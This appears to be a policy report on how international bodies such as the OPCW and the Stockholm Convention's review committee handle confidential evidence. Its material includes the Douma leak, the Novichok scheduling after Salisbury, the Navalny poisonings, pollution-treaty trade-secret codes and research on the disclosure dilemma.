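The OPCW could not easily answer them either. Arias told governments that the two men had incomplete information and were wrong. But the OPCW had kept its outside experts anonymous and much of its evidence confidential, so the public had to take his word for it. Member governments wanted more detail too. Syria sent written questions about the leak investigation in its OPCW mission's *Note Verbal* (2020), asking for answers as soon as possible and for the questions to be published on the OPCW's website.

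The dispute over toxicology shows how little an outsider could check. *Highly Protected* (Maté, 2026) quotes the OPCW's statement to the tribunal that Whelan's letters contained information from toxicologists omitted from the final report. Maté, who has long supported the dissenters, regards this as an admission that the OPCW suppressed evidence. The quoted passage confirms that the OPCW had the information and left it out, but doesn't explain why. A later OPCW investigation, published in 2023, consulted a different, unnamed toxicologist and concluded that the victims' symptoms were broadly consistent with very concentrated chlorine. Maté objects that the OPCW asked this expert to assess only selected witness accounts.

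Outsiders therefore have two conflicting expert opinions, one known through leaks and the other from an anonymous source. If the OPCW had published a non-confidential summary of the toxicologists' advice in 2019, along with its reasons for accepting or rejecting that advice, critics could have argued with those reasons. A body that bases a listing on withheld evidence can face the same kind of attack if someone leaks part of the file.

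The organisation could also have given dissenters a better way to raise objections. In ordinary inspections, inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations to the report. The Brussels panel similarly asked that everyone involved in the Douma investigation be able to report "differing observations" to member governments. Governments could then have heard the objections without anyone giving confidential files to a website.

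### Intrusions by governments

Outsiders have also tried to get into OPCW systems. In April 2018, four Russian intelligence agents tried to break into the organisation's wifi network from a car park next to its headquarters, according to Al-Bab. Arias said it was not the first time someone had targeted the OPCW.

The next day, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. Al-Bab doesn't say how he got it. The laboratory had detected BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and Lavrov suggested that this was the poison used, rather than the nerve agent Britain had named. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. Lavrov had reported one result accurately, but without the context needed to interpret it. To correct him, the OPCW had to reveal some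 of its testing methods.

The breach procedure is poorly suited to intrusions by a hostile government. The policy asks a state that appears responsible to explain how it handled the information, help resolve the matter and take legal action. A state that ordered its own intelligence service to carry out the intrusion has little reason to do any of this.

### What the remedies cannot repair

Even a well-run investigation does little to help the owner of a leaked secret. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The OPCW policy prescribes no compensation and leaves governments to decide whether their own law should provide any. A company could have a valuable process leaked and learn only who disclosed it. In the Douma case, the only reported compensation went to one of the men accused of breaking confidentiality.

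Penalties cannot make leaked information secret again. If the information is hazardous, the people at risk are not involved in the case, and the policy does not specifically provide for warning them or having the material taken down. The closest provision lets the Director-General propose immediate action to protect "legitimate interests". That phrase could perhaps cover public safety, but the provision's examples are the interests of states and of the OPCW.

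The conditions for waiving immunity are also poorly suited to leaks of hazardous information, because they require damage to have occurred. Someone might use a leaked method for making a poison years later, or use it without anyone tracing it to the leak. A staff member could therefore disclose something extremely dangerous and keep immunity because nobody had yet come to harm, even though potential damage counts towards the severity of a breach under the policy.

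An investigation into a leak can add to the danger. Its full report repeats details to everyone entitled to read it, and opening an investigation suggests that the leaked document is genuine. The OPCW's published report on the Douma leak gave the document's full title and the address of the website where it had appeared. This did little harm because the document was an engineering assessment that people were already discussing, but if it had contained instructions for a weapon, readers could have used the report to find them.

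For hazardous information, the rule on violations is the most useful part of the procedure, because it lets the OPCW act on careless handling while the information is still secret. This only works if the organisation limits the number of copies and checks how people handle files before anything goes missing. After the Douma leak, it introduced compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, who must also confirm every year that they understand the rules.

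## How were the Novichok nerve agents listed when their details were secret?

In November 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. Newspapers had written about the agents since 1991, but as late as 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they knew too little to comment on them. In 2018, someone used one in an English city, and the OPCW sent every member government a classified report that named the agent.

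Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a series of nerve agents that the Soviet Union appears to have developed in secret. Using them as weapons was illegal even before they were listed, because the convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. Under Schedule 1, governments must also declare certain work with the chemicals, and the OPCW can routinely inspect the facilities involved.

### What governments and scientists knew before 2018

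Much of the public information came from people who had worked in the Soviet programme, particularly the scientist Vil Mirzayanov, who published an article in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. McLeish, in *The Skripal case*, also describes a February 1997 Washington Times article that claimed to quote at length from a classified US Defense Department publication. The convention took effect two months later without any Novichok agents in its schedules.

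At least one government pursued the matter privately. According to *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (Wilson, 2018), Britain asked Russia in 2000 about the development of Novichoks and whether it planned to declare them. Russia replied that it had nothing to declare. Wilson, the British ambassador to the OPCW, gave this account in a speech accusing Russia of attempted murder, so it is partisan. It still suggests that Britain took the reports seriously 18 years before anyone formally proposed a listing. Britain may have asked in private because a public question would have drawn attention to the agents and hinted at what British intelligence knew.

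In *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (OPCW, 2012), written for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the expert board that advises the OPCW's Director-General said it had too little peer-reviewed information for a technical assessment. Its chair repeated in *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (Mogl, 2013) that the board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the agents. The sources the board listed included published literature, a scientific workshop and its members' own expertise, but no intelligence from governments. If a government did have good evidence, the board apparently never saw it, although it was the panel best placed to judge it.

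Some outside observers had already proposed revising the schedules. The board made no such recommendation, because it thought the convention's general definition of a toxic chemical covered any new agent. That was legally correct, but OPCW inspectors could still miss an agent that wasn't on the schedules. They identify chemicals on site by comparing samples with a reference database, and Mogl warned that restricting the database to scheduled chemicals might prevent them from detecting others.

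### The Salisbury reports

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that the poison was a Novichok and that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Russia denied responsibility and later told the UN Security Council that it had never developed, produced or stockpiled such chemicals.

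Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification. An OPCW team took blood from the three patients and samples from the places where they might have been exposed. It also obtained portions of the samples British officials had already collected, to compare results. Two outside laboratories analysed the blood and two others analysed the environmental samples.

The OPCW published a 12-paragraph version of its findings, the *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). The summary confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name it or call it a Novichok. The final paragraph refers governments to the full classified report for the name and structure. The public therefore had to rely on Britain's statements about what the chemical was.

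In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2018), Russia complained that Britain had forbidden the OPCW's experts to name the chemical in the summary. But Russia could read the name in the full report. Wilson told the Executive Council that Britain had asked the OPCW to send that report to every member government without redactions. The organisation's confidentiality rules would have allowed Britain to be much more restrictive.

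Even governments did not see everything, as the three sets of documents show:

| Document | Who could read it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Confirmation of Britain's identification, without the chemical's name or structure |
| Full report | All member governments | The name and structure, the main findings, and a record of who had handled the samples |
| Laboratories' own reports | OPCW staff, but not member governments | The detailed analyses |

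The OPCW kept the laboratories' reports from governments to protect their identities, as its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The summary gives no reason for omitting the chemical's name and structure, but the most likely reason is that this information could help someone make the chemical.

On 30 June, two more people were exposed to the poison in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW tested new samples and published another summary, which confirmed that the chemical was the same one (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW again gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report.

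### Lavrov's use of a laboratory report

Two days after the OPCW published its summary, Foreign Minister Lavrov claimed that a confidential laboratory report showed BZ, an incapacitating chemical, in the Salisbury samples. He associated BZ with NATO armies, identified the laboratory as Spiez, in Switzerland, and said he had obtained the information in confidence. According to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, Lavrov also confirmed in the same speech that the laboratory had found a Novichok agent, but the BZ claim drew more attention.

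A Spiez spokesman said that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, including whether it had taken part. Other governments could not check the quotation, because the OPCW did not share the laboratories' reports with them.

Üzümcü told a council meeting on 18 April that the result came from a control sample. He said the sample contained a precursor of BZ (a chemical used to make BZ) and that the full report recorded the finding. The head of the OPCW's laboratory also gave governments a technical briefing. Üzümcü said the OPCW would not publicly answer statements by national officials, even critical ones, and would clarify matters in council meetings instead. But the OPCW published his remarks, so its reply was effectively public.

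It is uncertain whether Lavrov had a genuine report. The Swiss delegation told the council that a report from its laboratory would not have used the wording he quoted, and McLeish doubts the quotation partly for that reason. Either way, Lavrov exploited the part of the evidence that even governments could not see. Governments that read the full report could at least see why the BZ precursor had appeared in the results, but everyone else had to decide whether to believe Lavrov or Üzümcü.

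### What a proposer has to share

Calls to change the schedules began within weeks of the attack. Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April, and two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. But Kelle points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that only a member government can start the process. Meanwhile, Üzümcü asked governments for information on new nerve agents and again consulted the Scientific Advisory Board, which in July advised the OPCW to consider changing the schedules. Russia sent more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds mentioned in scientific literature.

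The simplified procedure in Article XV of the convention lets the parties change a schedule without amending the treaty. The proposer must send the Director-General the text of the change and the information needed to assess it. Any other party may add information. The Director-General sends the proposal and all the information to every party, then evaluates how the change would affect the convention and circulates the evaluation. The 41-member Executive Council recommends adopting or rejecting the proposal. Its recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the full Conference decides.

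Unlike the Stockholm Convention, Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't specify what information a proposal must include. A government doesn't have to submit toxicity tests, cite published studies or disclose intelligence. It also has a reason to submit little, because whatever it sends goes to every other party, including any it suspects of making the weapon.

### Two rival proposals

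The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal in October 2018, and Russia submitted its own at the end of November. According to CBW Events, both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury. The governments therefore agreed that it belonged on the list. They disagreed about which other chemicals to add, what evidence to require and whether to mention Salisbury.

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
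|---|---|---|
| Chemicals proposed | Two families | Five families |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | Adopt, by consensus, 14 January 2019 | Reject, by vote, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection to the recommendation | Russia, April 2019 | Burundi, April 2019 |
| Conference decision, 27 November 2019 | Adopted | Adopted in modified form |

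Russia objected to the joint proposal partly over evidence. Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, said that Russia had asked the sponsors which scientific literature showed that one of their example chemicals was toxic, and whether they had researched it themselves. He complained that he had received no clear answers and suggested that the chemical might not exist.

The doubt about the chemical's existence was the weaker objection, because the chemical was an example of a family, and a family entry can cover chemicals that nobody has made yet. The request for evidence of toxicity was more reasonable, because the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1 include toxicity among the factors that governments should consider. The question about the sponsors' own research would have been awkward to answer. Saying they had studied the chemical could have revealed secret defence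 work, and saying they hadn't would have weakened their case.

Shulgin also claimed that the OPCW's staff had ignored the additional material Russia submitted. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) confirms that the Director-General circulated this material to all parties on 7 December, a week before his evaluation. Other governments therefore received Russia's evidence, though this does not establish how much weight the Director-General gave it in his evaluation. Shulgin wanted the council to consider the two proposals together, but the OPCW refused on procedural grounds.

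Russia dissociated itself from the council's decision on the joint proposal, recording its disagreement without blocking consensus. Reporters initially had to rely on delegates for news of the outcome. The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons agency agrees to ban Soviet-era nerve agents* quoted tweets by Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nolke. The text of the decision is now on the OPCW's public website as *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). It cites the OPCW's findings on Salisbury and Amesbury as part of the background to the listing.

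OPCW staff found that four of the five families in Russia's proposal met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*). A Canadian diplomat said that Russia had refused to remove the fifth family. The council then rejected the whole proposal, and the Russian embassy said the decision was political.

Russia objected to the joint proposal within the 90-day period. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" (quoted in Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*). Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia then revised its text and suggested merging the two. The governments could not agree on a merged proposal, but on 27 November they adopted both together by consensus. The changes took effect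 in June 2020.

The public still had trouble finding out what governments had agreed. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reported that the Russian embassy had not returned a call about Russia's proposal and that the OPCW had not elaborated on it. But by publishing the chemical families they wanted to control, governments gave outside chemists a good idea of what the classified reports on the Salisbury poison had named. *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), a journal article posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, states in its abstract that the proposals placed the agent within one of the two families Mirzayanov had described.

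### What moved governments to act

Publication alone did not lead to a listing. Mirzayanov's first article had been public for 27 years when the three governments proposed one. Published accounts of the chemistry also contradicted one another, and Kelle notes that nobody could independently verify which, if any, described the real Soviet agents. Mirzayanov's writings became more useful once governments had a confirmed sample to compare them with.

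Secret intelligence held by individual governments didn't lead to a listing either. Britain knew enough to question Russia in 2000, but would have struggled to persuade other governments without revealing its sources. Even if it had revealed them, Russia could still have denied that the agents existed.

After the attack in Salisbury, a government could support a listing without relying on an informant's account of a Soviet laboratory, because the OPCW had collected samples itself and four outside laboratories had tested them. It also became much harder to argue that Novichoks were only a rumour. The joint proposal came a little over seven months after the attack.

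The classified report probably mattered too, because it gave all governments the same information about the poison, including those without the intelligence or laboratories to identify it themselves. But Britain publicly accused Russia before the OPCW had tested anything, and the OPCW report came within six weeks of the attack, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the attack. The report identified the chemical but, as Wilson acknowledged, not who had made it. Governments could therefore agree on a listing while still disagreeing about who had tried to kill Skripal.

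Bargaining also played a part. Russia accepted the joint proposal only when the Conference adopted a version of Russia's own proposal alongside it. Russia had seen the full Salisbury report more than a year earlier, so new evidence is unlikely to explain its change of position.

### Navalny and poisons outside the schedule

The new entries did not cover the agent used in the next Novichok case. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. According to Kelle, laboratory analysis found a nerve agent that was related to the newly listed chemicals but not on any schedule. The OPCW again published a summary of a longer report and withheld from the public the details that could identify the agent. Using the agent was still illegal, but the routine declarations that the 2019 decision was meant to extend did not cover it. Kelle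 cites the case in a wider argument about how far a ban on all chemical weapons can depend on lists.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), they said that national laboratories had "conclusively confirmed" the toxin in samples from his body. They were slightly more cautious about the cause of death, calling poisoning "highly likely". Britain made the same distinction later in 2026 in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

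The five governments named the poison openly, unlike the OPCW in 2018 and 2020, but their evidence was harder for others to check. The samples were reportedly smuggled out of Russia (Meduza, *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin*, 2026). Several laboratories reportedly reached the same result independently, which is some reassurance. But the laboratories belonged to the accusing governments, and OPCW staff had not collected the samples, so outsiders can be less sure that nobody contaminated or switched them.

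The five governments said they were reporting Russia to the OPCW, according to Michigan Public (2026). Russia's ambassador to the organisation, Vladimir Tarabrin, responded that they had provided no evidence or expert opinion, according to the Bulgarian news report *Русия с официална нота за Навални* (2026). It is unclear whether the five governments shared their laboratory data with other members. If they did not, most governments had less evidence to examine than after Salisbury.

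Russia also argued that the OPCW had no authority over the case. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* describes a note to members in which Russia claimed that epibatidine fell outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tarabrin thought that toxins belonged only under the biological weapons treaty, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. That view is hard to reconcile with Schedule 1, which already includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The Scientific Advisory Board reviewed both entries in 2012 and found them appropriate.

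By October 2026, OPCW staff had drafted a decision to create a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. Britain backed it in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Such a network would let the OPCW choose the laboratories that test samples for a toxin like epibatidine, as it did for the nerve agent from Salisbury.

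## How do the chemical pollution treaties handle trade secrets in a listing review?

The Stockholm Convention's review committee can accept trade secrets as evidence, but it may not pass them on to the governments that make the final decision. Those governments have to rely on what the committee can publish. By contrast, after the Salisbury poisoning, every government in the Chemical Weapons Convention could read the classified report before voting on a listing. The Stockholm Convention also prevents anyone from treating health and safety information as secret, so confidential evidence affects some parts of a review much more than others.

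### What must stay open

Article 9(5) of the convention contains the health and safety rule but doesn't define health and safety information, so the committee had to work out which parts of a listing file the rule covered.

The committee began with provisional arrangements, which are available on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties. A government or observer could label specific items confidential if the secretariat or the committee agreed. The committee then drafted a fuller code of practice, which the Conference of the Parties adopted in 2007 in decision SC-3/9. The text is in the Stockholm Convention Secretariat's *Draft code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2008), which kept "draft" in its title despite the code's adoption.

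The code applies Article 9(5) to the two lists of information that the committee collects, which are in Annexes E and F of the convention:

| Document | Must stay open | May be confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile (Annex E) | Releases into the environment; hazards; how the chemical spreads and breaks down; monitoring data; exposure; existing risk assessments; status under other treaties | Production quantities and locations; uses |
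| Risk management evaluation (Annex F) | Risks of alternatives; effects of controls on health, farming and wildlife; public information and education; capacity for control and monitoring; national and regional controls already in place | Cost and feasibility of controls; cost, effectiveness and availability of alternatives; wider economic and social effects; waste disposal |

Nobody may label information confidential if it is already public, or if the law of the place it came from doesn't allow the label. A company therefore can't use the committee to get secrecy that it couldn't get under that law.

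The boundary between confidential and open information is unclear in places. Annex F counts "environmental and health costs" among the costs of controls and alternatives, and these aren't on the code's open list. But the convention takes precedence over the code, so a company would struggle to justify hiding an estimate of how many people a chemical had made ill. Data on releases must stay open even where production data are secret, so a rival might be able to estimate a factory's output from its emissions.

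Because of this division, the case that a chemical is harmful rests mainly on open evidence. Trade secrets matter more when the committee considers how quickly industry could stop using the chemical and which exemptions to recommend.

### One submission under the code

Suppose a trade association with observer status wants an exemption for a flame retardant used in one type of electrical cable. Its best evidence is a member company's production figures and the cost of redesigning the cable.

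The association should first try to make its case without confidential information. If it can't, it sends the sensitive pages separately, in hard copy, with a cover page and a "confidential" label on every page. It must also document why the information is confidential, which governments don't have to do when they classify their own information at the OPCW.

The secretariat or the committee's chair then discusses with the association whether the label is necessary and how members will see the papers. If they can't agree, the association may withdraw the information. This gives it some bargaining power, because a committee short of data may accept a weak confidentiality claim rather than lose the figures. In return, the association must, where practicable, supply a version without the confidential content, such as one that gives a range for production.

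Once the two sides agree, the secretariat confirms receipt and promises in writing to protect the papers. It keeps them in a locked place and logs each time someone takes them out or returns them. It may not put them in an electronic database unless the association consents. Staff can read them only if they need to know the contents and have signed a non-disclosure declaration.

Committee members must sign a declaration too. They can then read the papers together in a closed session or individually at the secretariat's offices, under supervision. If the association agrees, the secretariat can also send them copies. But members may choose not to receive confidential information, so two experts could vote on the same proposal after reading different evidence.

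The code forbids sending the papers to experts outside the committee for review. If none of the 31 members knows much about making cables, the committee can't show the redesign costs to someone who does.

The committee closes the meeting when it needs to discuss the figures, and it may invite the association to attend. The code does not similarly provide for inviting a company that sells a competing flame retardant, even though that company might be the most able to notice if the association had exaggerated the costs.

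The committee's decisions, recommendations and reports may not contain confidential information. After the review, the secretariat returns the papers or, if the association prefers, destroys them.

The code is much simpler than the OPCW's system. It has one level of secrecy instead of three, no procedure for investigating leaks, and no penalty for a member who breaks the declaration. Members may still have duties under their own countries' laws, and staff under UN rules.

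### Published reasons have to stand without the secret

Only committee members, authorised staff and the association may see the cable figures, so the committee can't show them to the Conference of the Parties, which has to approve any exemption. If the figures are the only reason for an exemption, the committee must find public evidence that supports the same conclusion or ask governments to trust its judgement.

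The code's section on scope covers the use in reports of "conclusions based on" confidential information, so the committee could apparently write that confidential data had shown the redesign to be too expensive, as long as it left out the data. Governments would then have to trust evidence they couldn't check. It would be safer to use the confidential figures to test whether public cost estimates are realistic, and to base the published reasons on those estimates.

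Returning or destroying the papers also makes a decision harder to reopen. If a government wanted to end the cable exemption ten years later, the committee might no longer have the figures used to justify it. This may not matter much for costs, because the committee would need new figures anyway.

The code requires the secretariat to publish the confidentiality rules, but it doesn't require a count of confidential submissions or closed sessions. Readers of a final report may therefore be unable to tell whether confidential evidence influenced it.

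The code also doesn't help when nobody submits the information, as Seppälä complained in 2025 about defence and some other sectors. The code lets a government label information about uses confidential for any reason, so it could protect military secrets as well as commercial ones. But the committee can only invite governments and observers to send information, and they can decline.

### The Rotterdam and Montreal rules

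The Rotterdam Convention covers international trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Listing a chemical there doesn't ban it. Each government decides whether to accept imports, and exporting countries must make sure their companies respect the decision. For most chemicals, a review starts after governments in at least two regions notify the secretariat that they have banned or severely restricted the substance.

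Article 14 of the treaty, reproduced in the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1998), prevents governments from treating the required contents of these notifications as confidential. Those contents include the chemical's uses and, where available, estimates of the quantities produced, imported, exported and used. The Stockholm code allows a government to keep both the uses and the quantities secret.

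The UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, says in its guidance on the Rotterdam Convention that governments should be able to share this information with each other or make it public. That could affect a Stockholm review of the same chemical, because information already in the public domain can't be confidential under the Stockholm code. A government that published its production estimate under one treaty couldn't then keep it confidential under the other.

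The treaties differ partly because of timing. In a Rotterdam notification, a government explains a restriction it has already adopted and usually gives national totals. The Stockholm committee asks for information before governments have agreed on a ban, and the details may come from individual companies. The Rotterdam rule also doesn't require a government to provide production figures it has never collected.

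Article 14 also prevents countries from treating safety advice, expiry dates and summaries of toxicity tests as confidential. It doesn't mention the full studies behind those summaries, and companies often leave those studies unpublished.

The Montreal Protocol, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, mainly has to protect commercial data after a substance is listed. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11*, each government reports how much of every controlled substance it produces, imports and exports in a year. If a government considers its figures confidential, the secretariat must keep them secret and combine them with other countries' figures in its reports. The secretariat also publishes a world total for each substance. Combining the figures protects them if several countries make the substance, but if only one does, the world total for production reveals that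 country's output.

Other governments can still obtain the confidential figures if they promise in writing not to disclose them. Governments in the Stockholm Convention decide whether to list the chemical, but the committee's code gives them no equivalent right.

### Why US organic regulators stopped accepting trade secrets

The National Organic Standards Board, which advises the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), tried a different form of confidential review and abandoned it. The board advises on the National List, which names the synthetic substances that organic farmers may use and the natural ones they may not. The list also covers non-organic ingredients in processed organic food, and anyone can petition to change it. It is a national list, and companies often want their substances on it because a listing allows their use. But the board also had to decide how to handle evidence it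 couldn't publish.

Petitioners to the National Organic Standards Board used to be able to mark parts of their petitions as confidential business information. Contractors who wrote technical reports for the board could ask for the confidential parts, but board members couldn't see them. A subcommittee's discussion paper, *Confidential Business Information in Petitions* (2013), explains that members sometimes couldn't tell whether a substance was synthetic, so the board had approved very few petitions that contained secrets. The guidelines didn't warn petitioners about this.

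Many petitioners also handled the confidentiality rules badly. Some labelled public information as secret or failed to explain their claims. Beyond Pesticides, an advocacy group, objected to two petitions, one for sulfuric acid, because the secrecy claims appeared to limit the board's review and lacked the required justification.

The subcommittee considered banning all confidential information, or banning it for ingredients and manufacturing processes but allowing it for supporting research. It also considered letting petitioners swear that a secret process met the board's criteria, for instance that it involved no undisclosed ingredients. Another option was for board members to sign confidentiality agreements and read the files themselves, much as Stockholm committee members do.

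Public commenters gave little support to sworn statements. Some also warned that sharing secrets with the National Organic Standards Board but not the public would be difficult and could damage the board's relationship with the public. In July 2013, the board's subcommittee proposed to refuse confidential information entirely. Petitioners would have to name every ingredient but wouldn't have to reveal exact recipes. They would describe the manufacturing process in enough detail for the board to classify the substance and judge its effects on health and the environment.

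The Organic Trade Association opposed the ban and, according to Beyond Pesticides' *MS/GMO Comments*, wanted accredited technical reviewers to examine confidential information instead. Beyond Pesticides supported the ban, but was uneasy that organic materials would face stricter disclosure rules than much more hazardous materials used in conventional farming. John Foster, a board member who worked for the company Earthbound, feared that fewer people would submit petitions.

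The board approved the ban by 14 votes to 1 in spring 2014, according to live notes in the Cornucopia Institute's *Track the Fireworks at the USDA Organics Meeting in TX #NOSB* (2014). USDA accepted the recommendation in its *National Organic Program; Notice of Availability of National List Petition Guidelines* (2016). Its current guidance, *How to File a Petition*, also rules out submitting a redacted version for publication. In that guidance, USDA asks for a "detailed description" of how the manufacturer makes the substance, which may be more than the subcommittee intended. Neither document compares the number of petitions before and after the change, so they don't show whether Foster was right.

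### Exclusion or closed review?

The American organic board's experience is only weak evidence against closed review. Its old procedure failed largely because the people voting couldn't read the confidential information, which members of the Stockholm committee can do. The board considered giving its members access but rejected the idea without trying it, because it expected an administrative burden and a loss of transparency.

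Refusing secret evidence also suits the organic board better than the Stockholm committee because most of the board's petitioners want its approval. A company that won't disclose its process risks losing permission to sell to organic farmers. In a Stockholm review, the manufacturer often wants to keep its chemical off the list. If the committee refused all confidential evidence, the manufacturer could withhold its production figures and then complain that the committee didn't understand the market.

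A company that asks for an exemption, though, is in much the same position as an organic petitioner, so the committee could reasonably expect it to make its case in public, where competitors and health groups could challenge it. A complete ban on secret evidence might still be too harsh on a small company that can't explain its needs without revealing a valuable formula. The committee could instead accept confidential figures only if the company also supplied a non-confidential summary strong enough to justify the exemption. The code already asks for a version without the secrets "to the extent practicable", so the main change would be to make that version compulsory.

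Closed review seems the better choice when the committee needs production data from a reluctant manufacturer. Governments could challenge its findings more easily if the Stockholm Convention adopted the Montreal Protocol's rule and let any government read the figures after promising to keep them secret. More people could then leak the figures, but a leak would mainly harm one company.

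## What is gained and lost when a body relies on evidence only it has read?

A body that accepts secret evidence can learn things that nobody would tell it in public, but everyone else then has to trust its reading of that evidence. The Stockholm committee accepts this trade-off on a small scale when it reads a company's figures in a closed session. Nuclear inspectors and pesticide regulators have accepted it with more at stake. Such a body may reach a wrong conclusion, and even when it is right, outsiders may have no good reason to believe it.

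### Why states keep evidence to themselves

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, sets out the main argument for secrecy. It starts from the fact that a government often knows another has broken a rule but keeps quiet because publishing the proof would hurt its own interests. When Germany released drone photographs showing evidence of mass graves during the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Serbian forces dug up the graves and scattered the remains.

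Carnegie and Carson call this problem the disclosure dilemma. It arises only if the government expects an "incrimination benefit", meaning that the evidence would help convict a rival or clear the government itself. The government must also face an "adaptation cost", the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response to what they learn. For example, an enemy whose calls were intercepted will change its phones, and a competitor that learns a firm's costs can undercut it. A government with proof against an ally faces no dilemma, because it doesn't want to share the proof.

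In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson argue that removing the sensitive details from evidence usually fails. A court or a team of inspectors may need the details that the government took out, and an interested party's unsupported claim carries little weight. Sharing the full evidence with a few trusted states doesn't solve the problem either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

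An international organisation with what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system can receive evidence privately, check it against other sources and publish only its conclusions. This works only if governments believe that the organisation can keep a secret and that its experts are impartial. The secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still used those systems because most other governments couldn't get in.

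The theory is about catching rule-breakers, and a listing usually accuses nobody, but the incentives are similar. A government that wants a chemical listed gains from proving that the chemical is dangerous, and may lose an informant by doing so. The theory fits information hazards less well. A government could share a hazardous method with little harm to itself because strangers bear most of the danger, so its willingness to share is not evidence that sharing is safe.

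### What the tests found

Carnegie and Carson first collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling sensitive information. They then compared what happened before and after the rules on secrecy changed in four fields.

| Field | Organisation | What changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Stronger protection for intelligence | Intelligence shared; suspected facilities |
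| Trade | World Trade Organization | Stronger protection for company data | Redactions in disputes; trade flows |
| War crimes | Tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda | Stronger protection for intelligence | Intelligence shared; indictments and arrests |
| Foreign investment | World Bank's arbitration centre | Weaker confidentiality | Redactions in disputes; foreign investment |

Of Carnegie and Carson's tests of their argument, the nuclear one, also the core of their 2019 article *The Disclosure Dilemma*, is the most relevant to weapons treaties. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mainly verified what governments declared about their own nuclear activities. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency began to accept intelligence from some members about others, according to a book review, *Briefly Noted* (2021). Carnegie and Carson's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*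 concludes that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it and left fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The test covers 14 countries, described as every case of nuclear proliferation. Going by the dates in the book's table of contents, eight of the 14 case histories end by 1991, so the evidence on what happened after the reforms comes from the other six: Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. With so few countries, one unusual case can change the overall result.

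Another problem is that the Cold War ended just as the IAEA was changing its rules. Its end could have made governments both readier to share intelligence and less interested in nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson discuss this alternative explanation at some length, but they also argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, so the two influences are hard to separate. The investment test helps a little, because confidentiality rules weakened in that case. If governments and firms share less when protection declines, a general trend towards openness can't explain the whole pattern.

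Secret sharing is also hard to count. Researchers are more likely to learn of it if someone later leaks, declassifies or discusses it, so a well-kept secret may never enter the data. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge in the draft chapter that outsiders are often unsure who disclosed what. If records from before the reforms are less complete than later ones, some of the apparent increase in sharing could be an increase in what became known.

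The tests measure cooperation, such as closed facilities and arrests, which are only indirect signs that the evidence was correct. A government might close a suspected site because inspectors had found a real weapons programme, or because it was tired of being accused. So the results give good reason to think that protection brings in more evidence, but they are a weaker guide to whether an organisation judges that evidence well.

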